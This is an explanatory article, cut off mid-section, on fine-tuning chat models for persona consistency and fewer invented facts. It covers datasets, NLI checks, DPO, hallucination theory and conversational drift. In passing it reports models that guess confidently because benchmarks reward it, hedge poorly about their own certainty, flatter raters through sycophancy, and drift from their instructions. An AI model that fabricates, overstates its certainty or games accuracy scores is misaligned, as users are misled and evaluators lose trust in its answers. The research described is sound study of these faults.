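# Fine-tuning chat models for consistent viewpoints and fewer invented facts

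## What do consistency and fabrication mean for a chat model?

A chat model is a language model trained to hold a conversation. Developers first train it to predict the next word in a very large body of text. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples or rewards. Developers use fine-tuning to give a model its manner, its role and sometimes its opinions. They also use it to reduce two common faults. A chat model can contradict itself or the role it plays, and it can state as fact things that are false or unsupported. Researchers call the second fault fabrication or hallucination. The two faults are separate problems, as a short exchange about surfing shows.

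The exchange comes from Wizard of Wikipedia, a collection of conversations between pairs of paid volunteers. One volunteer, the seeker, wants to learn about a topic, and the other, the wizard, can consult a Wikipedia passage when answering. Here the seeker would love to learn to surf but is terrified of sharks, and asks whether the wizard surfs. The wizard's passage defines surfing as riding the forward or deep face of a moving wave. The wizard replies, "I absolutely love to surf," and mentions the forward face of the wave in the rest of the sentence. When the seeker asks where, the wizard describes a little hidden cove nearby and adds that suitable waves occur mainly in the Pacific. The wizard added both the cove and the Pacific, since the passage for that turn refers only to "the ocean", with lakes and rivers as alternatives.

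Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues (2022), in *FAITHDIAL*, hired workers to rewrite replies of this sort. In the new version, the wizard cannot surf ("Remember, I'm just your virtual bot!") and then paraphrases the definition. The seeker's next question, about favourite surfing spots, no longer made sense, so the workers changed it to one about waves away from the ocean. The new wizard answers with lakes, rivers and standing waves, all of which the passage supports.

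Now suppose a developer had given the model a persona, a description of who it should be in the conversation, and that the persona included the sentence "I surf every weekend". The original replies fit it perfectly. They fit each other as well, since a keen surfer may well have a favourite cove. Yet from a chat model both are invented: it has never been in the water. Under the same persona it is the corrected reply that breaks character, and a checker that looked only for contradictions would pass the cove and flag the bot. (The human wizard may really have been a surfer. The line becomes a fabrication once a model learns to repeat it.)

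### What a reply is compared with

Each of the terms below compares a reply with something else, and they differ in what that something is.

| Term | The reply is compared with | A failure, in the surfing conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Role consistency | The persona or role that someone set from outside the conversation | "I'm just your virtual bot" from a model with a surfer persona |
| Absence of self-contradiction | The model's own earlier replies | Loving to surf, then never having tried it |
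| Consistency of stance | A position for, against or neutral on a stated question | Opposing shark culls, then backing one when the question returns in other words |
| Faithfulness | The text that the model was to rely on | "The Pacific" where the passage has "the ocean" |
| Factuality | The world, whatever text the model had | A cove "near me" from a computer program |

*Dialogue Natural Language Inference* (Welleck, Weston and colleagues, 2018) distinguished the first two rows. It defines a consistency error as an utterance that contradicts one of the speaker's previous utterances, and a persona consistency error as one that contradicts part of the persona. Its example of a consistency error is an early neural dialogue model that said it was a lawyer and, one question later, a doctor.

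A person can be both a lawyer and a doctor, but Welleck and colleagues count the pair as a contradiction because they extend the word to any two utterances "not likely to be said by the same persona". In this sense, looking forward to this weekend's basketball game contradicts disliking sporting events. The broad definition catches what would jar a listener, which is what a developer usually cares about. But the label depends on a guess about what sort of person talks this way, and the rare doctor with a law degree would be wrongly marked as inconsistent. Welleck and colleagues also assume that a contradiction always fits inside a pair of sentences, which would miss one that takes three: the speaker is older than Ben, Ben is older than Anna, and Anna is older than the speaker.

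Consistency of stance is the least settled of the five. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) come closest to addressing it in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, where they check whether a simulated person's beliefs stay the same over a whole conversation. They prepare diagnostic questions about the persona, infer from the dialogue so far how the speaker would answer each one, and compare that with the answer the persona implies. For example, one simulated therapy patient has social anxiety and avoids crowds. If the patient starts to show enthusiasm for large gatherings, the belief has changed, even if no two lines openly contradict each other. The reference answers all come from the persona, so the test does not cover an opinion that a model adopts on its own partway through. Some changes of stance are also not faults, because a good argument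 can justify changing an opinion in a way that it can't justify changing a persona's pet or profession.

### Unfaithful to the text, false of the world

Dziri and colleagues define faithfulness formally. Let *K* be the set of facts available at a given turn and *u* the reply. The reply is faithful to *K* if some non-empty subset of *K* entails it, meaning *u* cannot be false while every fact in that subset is true. A reply that no such subset entails is unfaithful, even if it is true.

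Taken literally, this definition also rules out the corrected surfing reply's remark that the speaker is a bot, since a Wikipedia sentence about waves does not entail it. Dziri and colleagues allow the remark because they think an ideal reply acknowledges that the speaker is a bot and admits ignorance when the available facts do not answer the question. So even a dataset built around faithfulness to a text needs another source for what the model may say about itself.

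Faithfulness to source documents is easier to pursue than truth. *Increasing Faithfulness in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue with Controllable Features* (Rashkin, Reitter and colleagues, 2021) presents it as a more limited goal for systems whose builders already trust the documents. If the documents are wrong, a faithful model repeats the error.

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses the Olympic Games to show that the two properties can diverge. In one example, a user supplies a document that says the 2024 Summer Games took place on Mars and asks where, according to the document, they were held. A model that answers "Paris" is factually correct but unfaithful to the document. In another example, the user supplies no document and asks about the latest Summer Games, and a model whose training data ends in September 2023 answers "Tokyo". That answer is consistent with the model's training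 data but false as of December 2024, the date used in the example.

Bang and colleagues reserve the word "hallucination" for output that conflicts with the input or the training data. They treat outdated knowledge as a separate problem of factuality, so they would not call the Tokyo answer a hallucination. Their practical reason is that the two problems have different remedies. Teaching a model to abstain (to reply that it does not know) removes fabricated content without adding knowledge, whereas giving it retrieved documents can correct its errors. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) makes the same distinction and points out that the definition affects what a benchmark measures. In everyday use, "fabrication" commonly covers both unsupported and false claims, so two reported hallucination rates may count quite different things.

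Unfaithful replies either contradict the source or add to it. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates contradiction with a summary that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome when the source document has it in Paris, and addition with a summary of an article about Paris that credits the city with Europe's largest rainforest. Neither is welcome in a summary. According to the paper, additions in open-ended dialogue may be acceptable or even necessary to keep the other person engaged, provided they introduce no false facts. Small talk consists largely of additions, and much of it is about the speaker, the subject on which a chat model has the least information.

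### Contradiction and missing support

Researchers use two tools to label these comparisons. One is a classifier for natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). They train the classifier on labelled sentence pairs, then run it on, for instance, a persona sentence and a reply.

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to score another model's replies. Abdulhai and colleagues write theirs as a function *J*(*x*, *y*), which equals 1 if the reply *y* is consistent with the reference *x* and 0 otherwise.

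Researchers treat the neutral label differently depending on whether they want consistency or faithfulness. Welleck and colleagues use an NLI classifier to penalise candidate replies that contradict the persona, and leave neutral ones alone. Rashkin and colleagues, who want replies that the evidence supports, group neutral and contradictory replies as "non-entailing". The claim about the hidden cove is neutral towards both the persona sentence "I surf every weekend" and the Wikipedia passage, so it passes the consistency test but fails the faithfulness test.

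Galetzka, Beyer and Schlangen (2023) express the same asymmetry in formulas in *Neural Conversation Models and How to Rein Them in*, their survey of the field up to 2022. They give a conversation model two sets of private information, persona facts and general facts. To be consistent with the persona, a contribution must agree with every persona fact. To be consistent with the knowledge base, it must represent at least one general fact correctly. They derive both requirements from the philosopher H. P. Grice's principle that speakers should try to make their contributions true. For a person, that principle covers both facts about their own life and facts about the world. But a chat model's persona has an invented life story, so the principle no longer gives one clear answer.

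### Two conventions about invented traits

Researchers have given opposite answers to whether a chat model may claim personal traits, depending on what they wanted the model for. Rashkin and colleagues study an agent meant to inform. It may not share unsupported or subjective information, including invented personal traits such as "I love dogs, too!" Welleck and colleagues work in the tradition of Persona-Chat, a collection of conversations between people playing short character profiles. Research in this tradition aims to make models engaging company. A persona is a set of personal facts that the model's replies should reflect, so a line about owning a dog is correct if the persona includes a dog, regardless of whether a program can own one.

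Even researchers who forbid invention disagree somewhat about whether a model should talk about itself accurately or not at all. Rashkin and colleagues estimate whether a reply is objective by using a word list to find first-person singular pronouns. Dziri and colleagues' workers wrote "I'm just your virtual bot" to correct a fabrication, but its pronoun would count against the reply on this measure. The word list is a rough proxy, though, and Rashkin and colleagues relied more on human ratings for their conclusions.

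Much of the available training text conflicts with the stricter convention. Gros, Li and Yu (2022), in *Robots-Dont-Cry*, collected human ratings of about 900 two-turn dialogues from nine sources, asking whether a machine could truthfully say each reply. They give "That movie made me cry" as an example of a reply it could not. In some sources that developers commonly use to train dialogue systems, raters judged 20 to 30 per cent of utterances impossible for a machine. The ratings differed little between raters who pictured a digital assistant and those who pictured a futuristic humanoid robot.

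Developers of current general-purpose models need both conventions at once, because the same model answers factual questions and plays fictional characters. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith, January 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, applies honesty norms to sincere assertions but not to performative ones, which both speakers know are not a direct expression of the model's own views. Playing a role at a user's request is therefore not lying. Businesses that build on Claude may give it a persona with another name and personality, but they may not have it claim to be human when someone directly and sincerely asks.

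By that test, whether the surfing reply is acceptable depends on what the user understands. It is harmless from a character that the user has set up, but much harder to defend from a product's assistant when the user has no idea that it is playing a role. Neither the persona nor the Wikipedia passage includes information about what the user understands.

### How fine-tuning changes a model

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's parameters to make some replies more likely and others less likely.

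Supervised fine-tuning does this with example replies. Rashkin and colleagues trained their dialogue models by minimising the cross-entropy loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{CE} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(y_i \mid y_{<i}, x, e)$$

Here *y*₁ to *yₙ* are the *n* tokens of the example reply; *y*₍<ᵢ₎ are the tokens before position *i*; *x* is the conversation so far; *e* is the evidence, such as the Wikipedia passage; and *p* is the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. A token to which the model gave probability 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the sum, and one to which it gave 0.1 adds about 2.3, so training focuses on the tokens to which the model gave low probability. To train on a persona, a developer can put the persona sentences in place of the evidence. The loss has no term for truth, so if the original surfing reply is in the training set, the model learns "love to surf" in the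 same way as it learns "forward face of a moving wave".

Reinforcement learning trains a model on scores instead of examples. The model writes its own replies, a scorer gives each one a number called the reward, and an algorithm shifts the model towards replies that score well. Usually, people first compare pairs of replies, and developers train a separate reward model to predict their choices. The algorithm then maximises the reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, since the reward model is only accurate for the kind of text it was trained on. The reward can also come from other sources. Abdulhai and colleagues use an LLM judge, which scores each turn for consistency. This reward gives full marks to an invented detail, such as a hidden cove, if the model stays consistent about it. That suits their purposes because their models stand in for patients and students,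 and a simulated patient needs an invented life.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from the comparisons without the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began from the same goal, reward minus a penalty for drift, and worked out what the best possible model would look like for any given reward. Turned around, the result expresses the reward through the model's own probabilities, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when two replies answer the same prompt. What remains is a loss that a developer can minimise directly on preference pairs, each made up of two replies to one prompt with one marked as better:

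$$\mathcal{L}_{DPO} = -\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\log\sigma\bigl(\beta\log g(y_w)-\beta\log g(y_l)\bigr)\Bigr], \qquad g(y)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y\mid x)}$$

In this formula, *x* is the prompt, *y_w* the preferred reply and *y_l* the rejected one. 𝔼 is the average over all such triples in the dataset. π_θ is the model in training, with parameters θ, and π_ref is a fixed reference copy, normally the model as it was after supervised fine-tuning. Each gives the probability of a whole reply, so *g*(*y*) is the factor by which training has changed the probability of *y*. The logistic function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference.

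At the start the two models are identical, both logarithms are zero, and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred reply and halves that of the rejected one, with β at 0.1, the loss falls to about 0.63. Each step makes the preferred reply more likely and the rejected one less likely, with larger changes for pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the model's output could degenerate. Their experiments used models of up to six billion parameters, small by present standards, but the method spread widely. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits it with simpler implementation and more stable training than the two-stage recipe.

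The two versions of the surfing reply can serve as a preference pair. For an informative agent, the corrected reply is *y_w* and the one with the invented hidden cove is *y_l*. For a companion with a surfer persona, a developer would swap the labels, and the same formula would train the model just as efficiently to invent details.

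## Why do chat models contradict themselves and invent facts?

Some of chat models' contradictions and invented facts come from the initial training on general text, some come from the conversations and facts that developers use for fine-tuning, and some appear only in use, as a conversation gets longer. In experiments, errors rose or fell when researchers changed the facts in a model's training data or the form in which it receives the conversation so far. Two other common explanations still rest mostly on inference: that the usual training loss penalizes contradiction too little, and that benchmarks lead models to guess.

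### A loss that rewards plausible text

The cross-entropy loss depends only on the probability that the model gives to the actual next token of the example. If a speaker in the training text says "I have no pets" and then talks about cooking, a model that put 10 per cent of its probability on a remark about "my dog" has the same loss as one that put that 10 per cent on a remark about hiking. Training still makes contradictions rarer, because people seldom contradict themselves and the model learns to imitate them. But contradictions carry no extra penalty, and "I'm a lawyer" and "I'm a doctor" are both ordinary answers to a question about work. The lack of an extra penalty follows from the formula, but how many of the contradictions in current models it accounts for is a guess.

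For invented facts the theory is more precise. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a paper mostly from OpenAI, prove that a model fitted to perfectly accurate text will still produce falsehoods. They compare writing a true statement with an easier task, recognising one:

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{iiv} \;-\; \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} \;-\; \delta$$

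Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, and 𝓥 and 𝓔 are the sets of valid and false statements that it might plausibly produce. The term err_iiv (for "is it valid?") is the error rate when the model is used to classify statements as valid or false. It is tested on an equal mix of true statements from the training distribution and random falsehoods, and a statement counts as accepted if the model gives it a probability above 1/|𝓔|. The term δ measures calibration as the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the accepted statements and their share of the training distribution.

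Suppose a person's birthday never appeared in the training text. One date is true and 364 are false. The model has no evidence favouring any date, so it gives each a probability of 1/365. This is just under the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects them all. It is right about the false half of the mixture and wrong about the true half, so err_iiv is one half. Since δ is zero, the bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.7 per cent. The model actually names a wrong date 364 times in 365, which is also 99.7 per cent.

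A model could avoid inventing facts by always answering "I don't know", but it would then match the training text poorly, and δ would be large. Kalai and colleagues show that whenever δ is not zero, a simple rescaling of the model's probabilities would lower the cross-entropy loss, so training tends to reduce δ.

The result gives a rule of thumb for arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from other facts. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text occur exactly once, the model should get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong before any further training. It should rarely get a country's capital wrong, because the text repeats capitals many times. Invented book and article references fit the rule less well, since many pages usually mention the same publication. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the same four researchers' version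 of the argument in *Nature*, suggests that neural networks are worse than databases at storing titles.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the rule by controlling how often each fact occurred. They first trained bigram models, which choose each item by looking only at the one before, each on 10,000 film records listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. As they raised the share of facts seen only once from 0 to 100 per cent, the share of false records in the output rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50 per cent. Large language models that they fine-tuned on short biographies showed the same relationship. Repeating as little as 5 per cent of the training examples, which deliberately worsens calibration, cut fabrication by up to 40 per cent without changing which facts occurred once. The reduction was significant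 in six of the eight configurations they tried. Because Miao and Kearns set the frequencies themselves, the results are evidence that frequency affects how much models fabricate, but film records are very different from open conversation.

### Fabrications in the training conversations

The theorem assumes training text without errors, but dialogue data contains many. In *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models* (2022), Dziri, Milton and colleagues audited three collections of conversations in which people had a source text at hand: Wizard of Wikipedia, CMU-DoG (about films) and TopicalChat. Two linguists judged whether the source supported each reply in random samples of 200. The researchers then fine-tuned three models on each collection, and the linguists judged 200 replies from each model in the same way. The table gives the percentage of replies that were wholly or partly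 unsupported.

| Collection | Human replies | GPT-2 | DoHA | CTRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wizard of Wikipedia | 62.0 | 81.2 | 68.5 | 36.0 |
| CMU-DoG | 66.5 | 81.5 | 72.5 | 67.0 |
| TopicalChat | 63.9 | 79.0 | 78.0 | 65.2 |

Crowd workers who labelled a larger sample of 4,000 replies from Wizard of Wikipedia found an even higher share unsupported, 74.4 per cent. These figures measure whether replies are faithful to the source, not whether they are true, and they count any opinion or personal experience as unsupported. Personal disclosure, like the wizard's love of surfing, made up more than half of the unsupported human replies in every collection. Dziri and colleagues attribute this to loose incentives, which let workers ignore the source, draw on what they already knew or even take on a fictional persona.

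GPT-2, a general language model from 2019, amplified the habit in all three collections. On Wizard of Wikipedia, it also made different kinds of mistakes from people. People mostly mixed supported and unsupported content, and only 19.7 per cent of their replies had no support at all, compared with 66.0 per cent of GPT-2's. The model had learned to make chatty remarks better than it had learned to use the source.

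CTRL, Rashkin and colleagues' model with control labels for objective and supported replies, did much better on Wizard of Wikipedia. But the linguists called 42 per cent of its replies there uncooperative. Many copied large parts of the passage with little regard for what the other speaker had said.

The audit showed that the data contained fabrications and that most of the models produced a larger share of them. Dziri and colleagues offer two hypotheses for the increase but tested neither. The first is that a model in training always continues from correct text, but in use it continues from its own words, so an early invention leads to further ones. The second is that developers make models pick words partly at random, so the models sometimes pass over a well-supported reply. The audit also did not compare these models with ones trained on clean conversations, a comparison that FaithDial's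 rewritten dialogues later made possible.

### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

Fine-tuning can also encourage a model to invent facts even when every training example is true. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this with PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* Before any fine-tuning, they asked the model factual questions such as "Where is Benedict located?" 170 times each, varying the sample questions in the prompt. They classed a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly, which was the case for 36 per cent of the questions. They then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested the resulting models on new questions. The models had no documents to consult and could answer only from earlier training, so the researchers treated a drop in accuracy as a sign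 of fabrication.

The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When Gekhman and colleagues stopped training at the best point, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, it had picked up most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones, and leaving the unknown ones out made almost no difference. After 50 passes it reproduced every example, and by then the unknown ones had done harm. A linear fit describes the pattern:

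$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

Accuracy is in per cent, *k* is the share of the training set made up of known examples that the model has learned, and *u* is the share made up of unknown examples that it has learned. If half the set is unknown, learning all of that half should lower accuracy by about four points. Measured accuracy fell from 43.0 per cent at its best point to 38.8 per cent at the end of training. Training on a set made up entirely of unknown facts did far more damage, lowering accuracy from 95.6 to 55.8 per cent on questions that the original model had answered reliably.

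The harm also spread to types of question that were not in the fine-tuning data. Learning unfamiliar locations, for instance, could lead to more wrong answers about who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that the model probably learns a general habit of answering without grounds. Consistent with this, they replaced the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know", trained on the half-unknown set again, and found that long training no longer reduced accuracy on the questions the model answered. At the best stopping point, the new model answered 58.7 per cent of the test questions and got 61.8 per cent of those right.

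The study covered one model and short factual questions, and later work has broadly agreed with it. Gekhman and colleagues cite multiple-choice experiments by Ren and colleagues (2024) that had matching results. They also cite FLAME, a 2024 study by Lin and colleagues, in which a model became less factual after fine-tuning on text written with the help of retrieved documents. They add that Meta deliberately aligned the fine-tuning examples for its Llama 3 models with what the models had already learned. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reviews two studies relevant to the mechanism. Kang and colleagues found that fine-tuned models answered unfamiliar questions with the kind of reply that was paired with unfamiliar examples in training. Sun and colleagues found that newly learned answers became more probable even in unrelated contexts.

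None of these experiments trained a model on a persona, but they suggest how such training could go wrong. A model can learn to copy from a persona in its prompt, but if the example replies add details found in neither the persona nor any document, such as the surfer's hidden cove, the model practices making claims without a source.

### Tests that give no credit for "I don't know"

Developers already work hard to remove fabrications after the first stage of training. To explain why so many survive, Kalai and colleagues compare models to students taking an exam. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. A model that always guesses when unsure will therefore score higher than an otherwise identical model that admits it is unsure. If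 developers use such scores to choose their data, training methods and releases, they will tend to end up with models that guess when unsure.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that only one, WildBench, gave even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) reports the same flaw in four other benchmarks and points out that it is worst in multiple-choice tests, where a blind guess has a fair chance of scoring.

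Ranking models by accuracy alone can favour a model that gives far more wrong answers. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini ranks above GPT-5-mini on accuracy, with 20.6 per cent of its answers correct against 16.0 per cent. But o4-mini got 76.8 per cent of the questions wrong, while GPT-5-mini got only 20.8 per cent wrong because it declined to answer most of them.

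In February 2026 Kalai and colleagues tested a simple way to reduce errors in Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice, compared its two answers, and abstained if they disagreed. All four models made fewer errors, but their accuracy also fell (GPT-5's from 49 to 42 per cent), so a developer using accuracy, the usual score, would have rejected the method. When the scoring deducted a point for each wrong answer, the method improved every model's score.

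When a model invents a fact, its answer tends to vary between attempts, and the remedy relies on this link between the two faults. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if the date was known, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. Comparing repeated answers would not catch a model that had learned to give the same invented answer every time.

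These results show that accuracy scores reward guessing, but not how far the scores have shaped the models. Kalai and colleagues did not compare models trained under different scoring rules, and Santosh Vempala (2025), presenting *Why Language Models Hallucinate* before the *Nature* version added its experiment, called the work "entirely theoretical". OpenAI also released GPT-5-mini after o4-mini even though GPT-5-mini was less accurate, so developers can resist the incentive. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* offers somewhat more direct support, citing a result by Yin that links reinforcement learning on school mathematics problems to hallucinated tool use, a setting in which the model should sometimes have declined.

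Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) argue in *Incentives or Ontology?* that fabrication comes from the transformer, the neural network design behind nearly all current language models. A transformer must always produce a next token, and it learns which words occur together without any contact with the things they refer to. Where the training text is thin, it fills the gap with something that sounds coherent. A low probability, they say, reflects a lack of precedent in the text, not an awareness that the model doesn't know. They conclude that no reward could teach a model when to abstain. They report that their "Licensing Oracle", an external program that checks claims against a structured store of facts and blocks those that fail, prevented every false answer in their tests.

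Kalai and colleagues, like Ackermann and Emanuilov, trace fabrication to gaps in the training text, so the two sides disagree less about its origin than the rebuttal implies. Kalai and colleagues' theorem also holds for any design of model, transformer or not. The two sides mainly disagree about whether a model can learn when to abstain, and the evidence goes against Ackermann and Emanuilov. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, the model trained to say "I don't know" was right on 61.8 per cent of the questions it chose to answer, compared with 43.0 per cent for the model that answered everything. If it had abstained at random, the two figures would have been about the same. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) also cites work by Kadavath and colleagues in which larger models estimated fairly well how likely they were to be right. The success of an external checker shows that checking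 works when the facts are in the store, but it does not rule out a remedy inside the model.

Models' statements about their own certainty are a much weaker guide. *Wrong with Confidence*, published in November 2026, found that models hedged 24.7 per cent of their wrong answers and 11.1 per cent of their right ones, a real difference but too small to be much use to a reader. When a question left out whom or what it was about and the models answered anyway, only 5.7 per cent of the answers mentioned the missing context or stated what they had assumed. One would expect this from models that learned to guess, though it could have other causes.

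*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* lists a separate explanation based on reinforcement learning from human ratings, since raters favour replies that agree with them (the problem of sycophancy). In an essay carried by ScienceAlert, Wei Xing argues that users want confident answers, and that a system that first works out how certain it is needs more computing power, which raises costs. If Xing is right, better benchmarks would remove only part of the pressure to guess.

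*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* describes a proof by Xu and colleagues (2024) that no language model can match the truth on every input. OpenAI argues in *Why language models hallucinate* that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain. Both can be correct, since a model that answers "I don't know" fails to match the true answer but doesn't invent one.

### Drift in long conversations

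Persona drift develops over many turns, so a test of single replies would miss it. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had pairs of chatbots talk to each other, each with its own system prompt (instructions that a developer places before the conversation). The models, including LLaMA2-chat-70B and GPT-3.5, departed significantly from their instructions within eight rounds.

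Li and colleagues attribute part of the drift to attention, the calculation by which a transformer weights earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. The weights add up to one, so as a conversation grows, they are shared between the instructions at the start and more and more other text. They found that attention to the instructions decays over long exchanges, and report that changing the calculation to counteract this compared favourably with two strong alternatives. That supports their explanation, although they say only that attention "plays a role".

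Lu and colleagues (2026) studied a different persona, the helpful assistant that developers build into a chat model through training. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) reports that Lu and colleagues found an "Assistant Axis" in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. In long conversations models move along this axis, especially if the user is vulnerable or the talk turns to reflection on the model itself. So "drift" has two meanings. A model told to play a gruff sailor drifts in Li and colleagues' sense if it starts to sound like an ordinary assistant, but the same change brings it back toward the trained-in persona that Lu and colleagues studied.

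To study where conversations end up, Ko and Geiping ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics, assigning one model to support a statement and the other to oppose it. They turned each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together, and subtracted the average for the topic. When a model debated a copy of itself, its replies gradually moved towards a region typical of that model, which they call an attractor-like basin. The same pattern appeared when both copies had neutral roles, and when Ko and Geiping repeated selected debates with different random seeds.

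One of their statistics is weaker than it looks. To measure how well separated the basins are, they divide the average squared distance between a model's final replies and those of its nearest neighbour by the spread of the model's own final replies. They take a score above one as a sign of separation, and every model passes. But the score expands to

$$S = 1 + \frac{W_B + \lVert \mu_A - \mu_B \rVert^2}{W_A}$$

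where *W* is the spread of each model's replies and *μ* their average position. It cannot fall below one, and two models with identical replies would score two. Five of the eight models in their table score between 1.5 and 2.05. The diverging paths and the repeated runs are better evidence that the basins exist.

Pairs of different models influenced each other unequally. Claude Haiku tended to pull its partners towards its own style, including its habit of commenting on the discussion, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily pulled. The measure uses embeddings, which mix style with content, so a model can move a long way on it without contradicting its persona. Ko and Geiping also cite Anthropic's 2025 report that more than 90 per cent of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to messages made up largely of symbols. The cause is poorly understood,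 but one suggestion is that each copy slightly amplifies the other's tendencies.

In conversations between models, some drift comes from confusion over who said what. In *SPASM*, Luo and Laban (2026) had one model play a client with a persona and another respond to it. They compared an ordinary transcript with one relabelled for each model, so that its own lines appeared as "self" and the other's as "partner". The wording, turn order and models stayed the same. They measured drift by asking the client about its concerns, emotions and motivations before the conversation and again at intervals, and comparing the embeddings of its answers. Relabelling reduced drift in all three models they tested. Human checkers found that it also eliminated echoing, in which one speaker gradually takes on the other's language and views. In an ordinary chat with a person, the model's own turns already carry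 a separate label, so relabelling matters most to developers who have models talk to each other to produce training conversations.

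## How are conversations labelled to teach a consistent persona?

Developers use two kinds of labelled data to teach a consistent persona. The first is conversations paired with a description of the speaker, so that a model can learn to talk like the person described. The second is pairs of lines labelled by whether they contradict each other. People wrote the conversations in the early collections, but language models now write many of them, which makes them cheap and plentiful. For contradiction labels, though, a small set that people wrote worked better in a direct comparison than a much larger set that researchers derived by rule.

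### From Twitter accounts to written profiles

An early attempt used only the names of Twitter accounts as labels. In *A Persona-Based Neural Conversation Model*, Li, Galley and colleagues (2016) began with a model trained on 25 million snippets of Twitter conversation. The model generated "Los Angeles" when asked where it lived, "Madrid" when asked which city it lived in, and "England" when asked which country. Many different people had answered such questions in the training data, and the model generated the most likely answer to each wording.

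Li and colleagues gave the model a separate embedding for each of 74,003 frequent Twitter users. The model receives the speaker's embedding at every step as it writes a reply. Training adjusts the embeddings along with the rest of the model, so users who write alike end up with similar embeddings. If one British-sounding user has mentioned living in the UK, the model tends to say the same when replying as another British-sounding user who never mentioned it. This helps consistency, but the second user may not live in the UK.

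The researchers did not label anyone's age or home town, which they thought would be "tremendously expensive". Judges compared a model that used speaker embeddings with one that didn't, on 24 pairs of related questions, such as which country and which city the speaker lived in. Leaving out ties, they found the model with embeddings more consistent in 56.7 per cent of cases, not much better than chance. One simulated user named business as a major and then claimed to have studied psychology at college. Developers also can't use an embedding to write a new character, because people can't read embeddings.

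In *Personalizing Dialogue Agents*, Zhang, Dinan and colleagues (2018) described personas in sentences instead of numbers. To build their dataset, Persona-Chat, they paid crowdworkers to write 1,155 personas of at least five short sentences each. The only example the workers saw began "I am a vegetarian. I like swimming." Other workers rewrote the personas in different words. For example, the new version of a sentence about a father who worked for Ford could mention the car industry but not the word "Ford". Zhang and colleagues then paired workers at random, gave each a persona, and asked them to get to know each other in a chat of six to eight turns apiece. This produced 10,907 dialogues containing 162,064 utterances.

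Giving a model a persona did little to make it more consistent. People chatted with several models and rated their consistency from 1 to 5. The best model scored 3.44 with a persona and 3.36 without one, a gap well within the margin of error for 100 conversations each. Human speakers scored 4.36. The training conversations mattered much more, since the same type of model without a persona scored only 2.06 after training on film subtitles. Personas did make the models easier to recognise. When people had to choose which of two personas their partner had, they were right 81 per cent of the time if the model had a persona and 59 per cent if it did not.

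Critics have found several faults in the data. Workers tended to repeat their persona's words, even though the software rejected obvious copying. In Zhang and colleagues' own tests, a simple word-matching program picked the correct next line 41.0 per cent of the time with the original persona, 20.7 per cent with the rewritten persona and 21.4 per cent with none, so its whole advantage came from shared words. Jandaghi, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Persona-based Conversational Dataset Generation with Large Language Models*, add that the collection is small, hard to update with new topics, and includes personas that contradict themselves. *A Survey of Personality, Persona, and Profile in Conversational Agents and Chatbots* (2024) calls the dialogues "remarkably plausible" but points out that a random combination of facts is not a personality. Such combinations can also be contradictory.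 *ComperDial* (2024), a later collection that assembled personas this way, gives the example of someone aged 25 who had worked for a company for 20 years, and whose age had to be replaced.

Persona-Chat also contains many invented facts. In a sample conversation, one worker's persona likes skiing and Cheetos, hates Mexican food, has been to Mexico four times this year and has an unhappy marriage. The worker says, "I do not have children at the moment," and later claims to have little time for television, but the persona mentions neither. Anyone playing a role from five sentences would have to invent such details, and a model trained on these conversations can learn to do the same.

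### Making contradictions by rule

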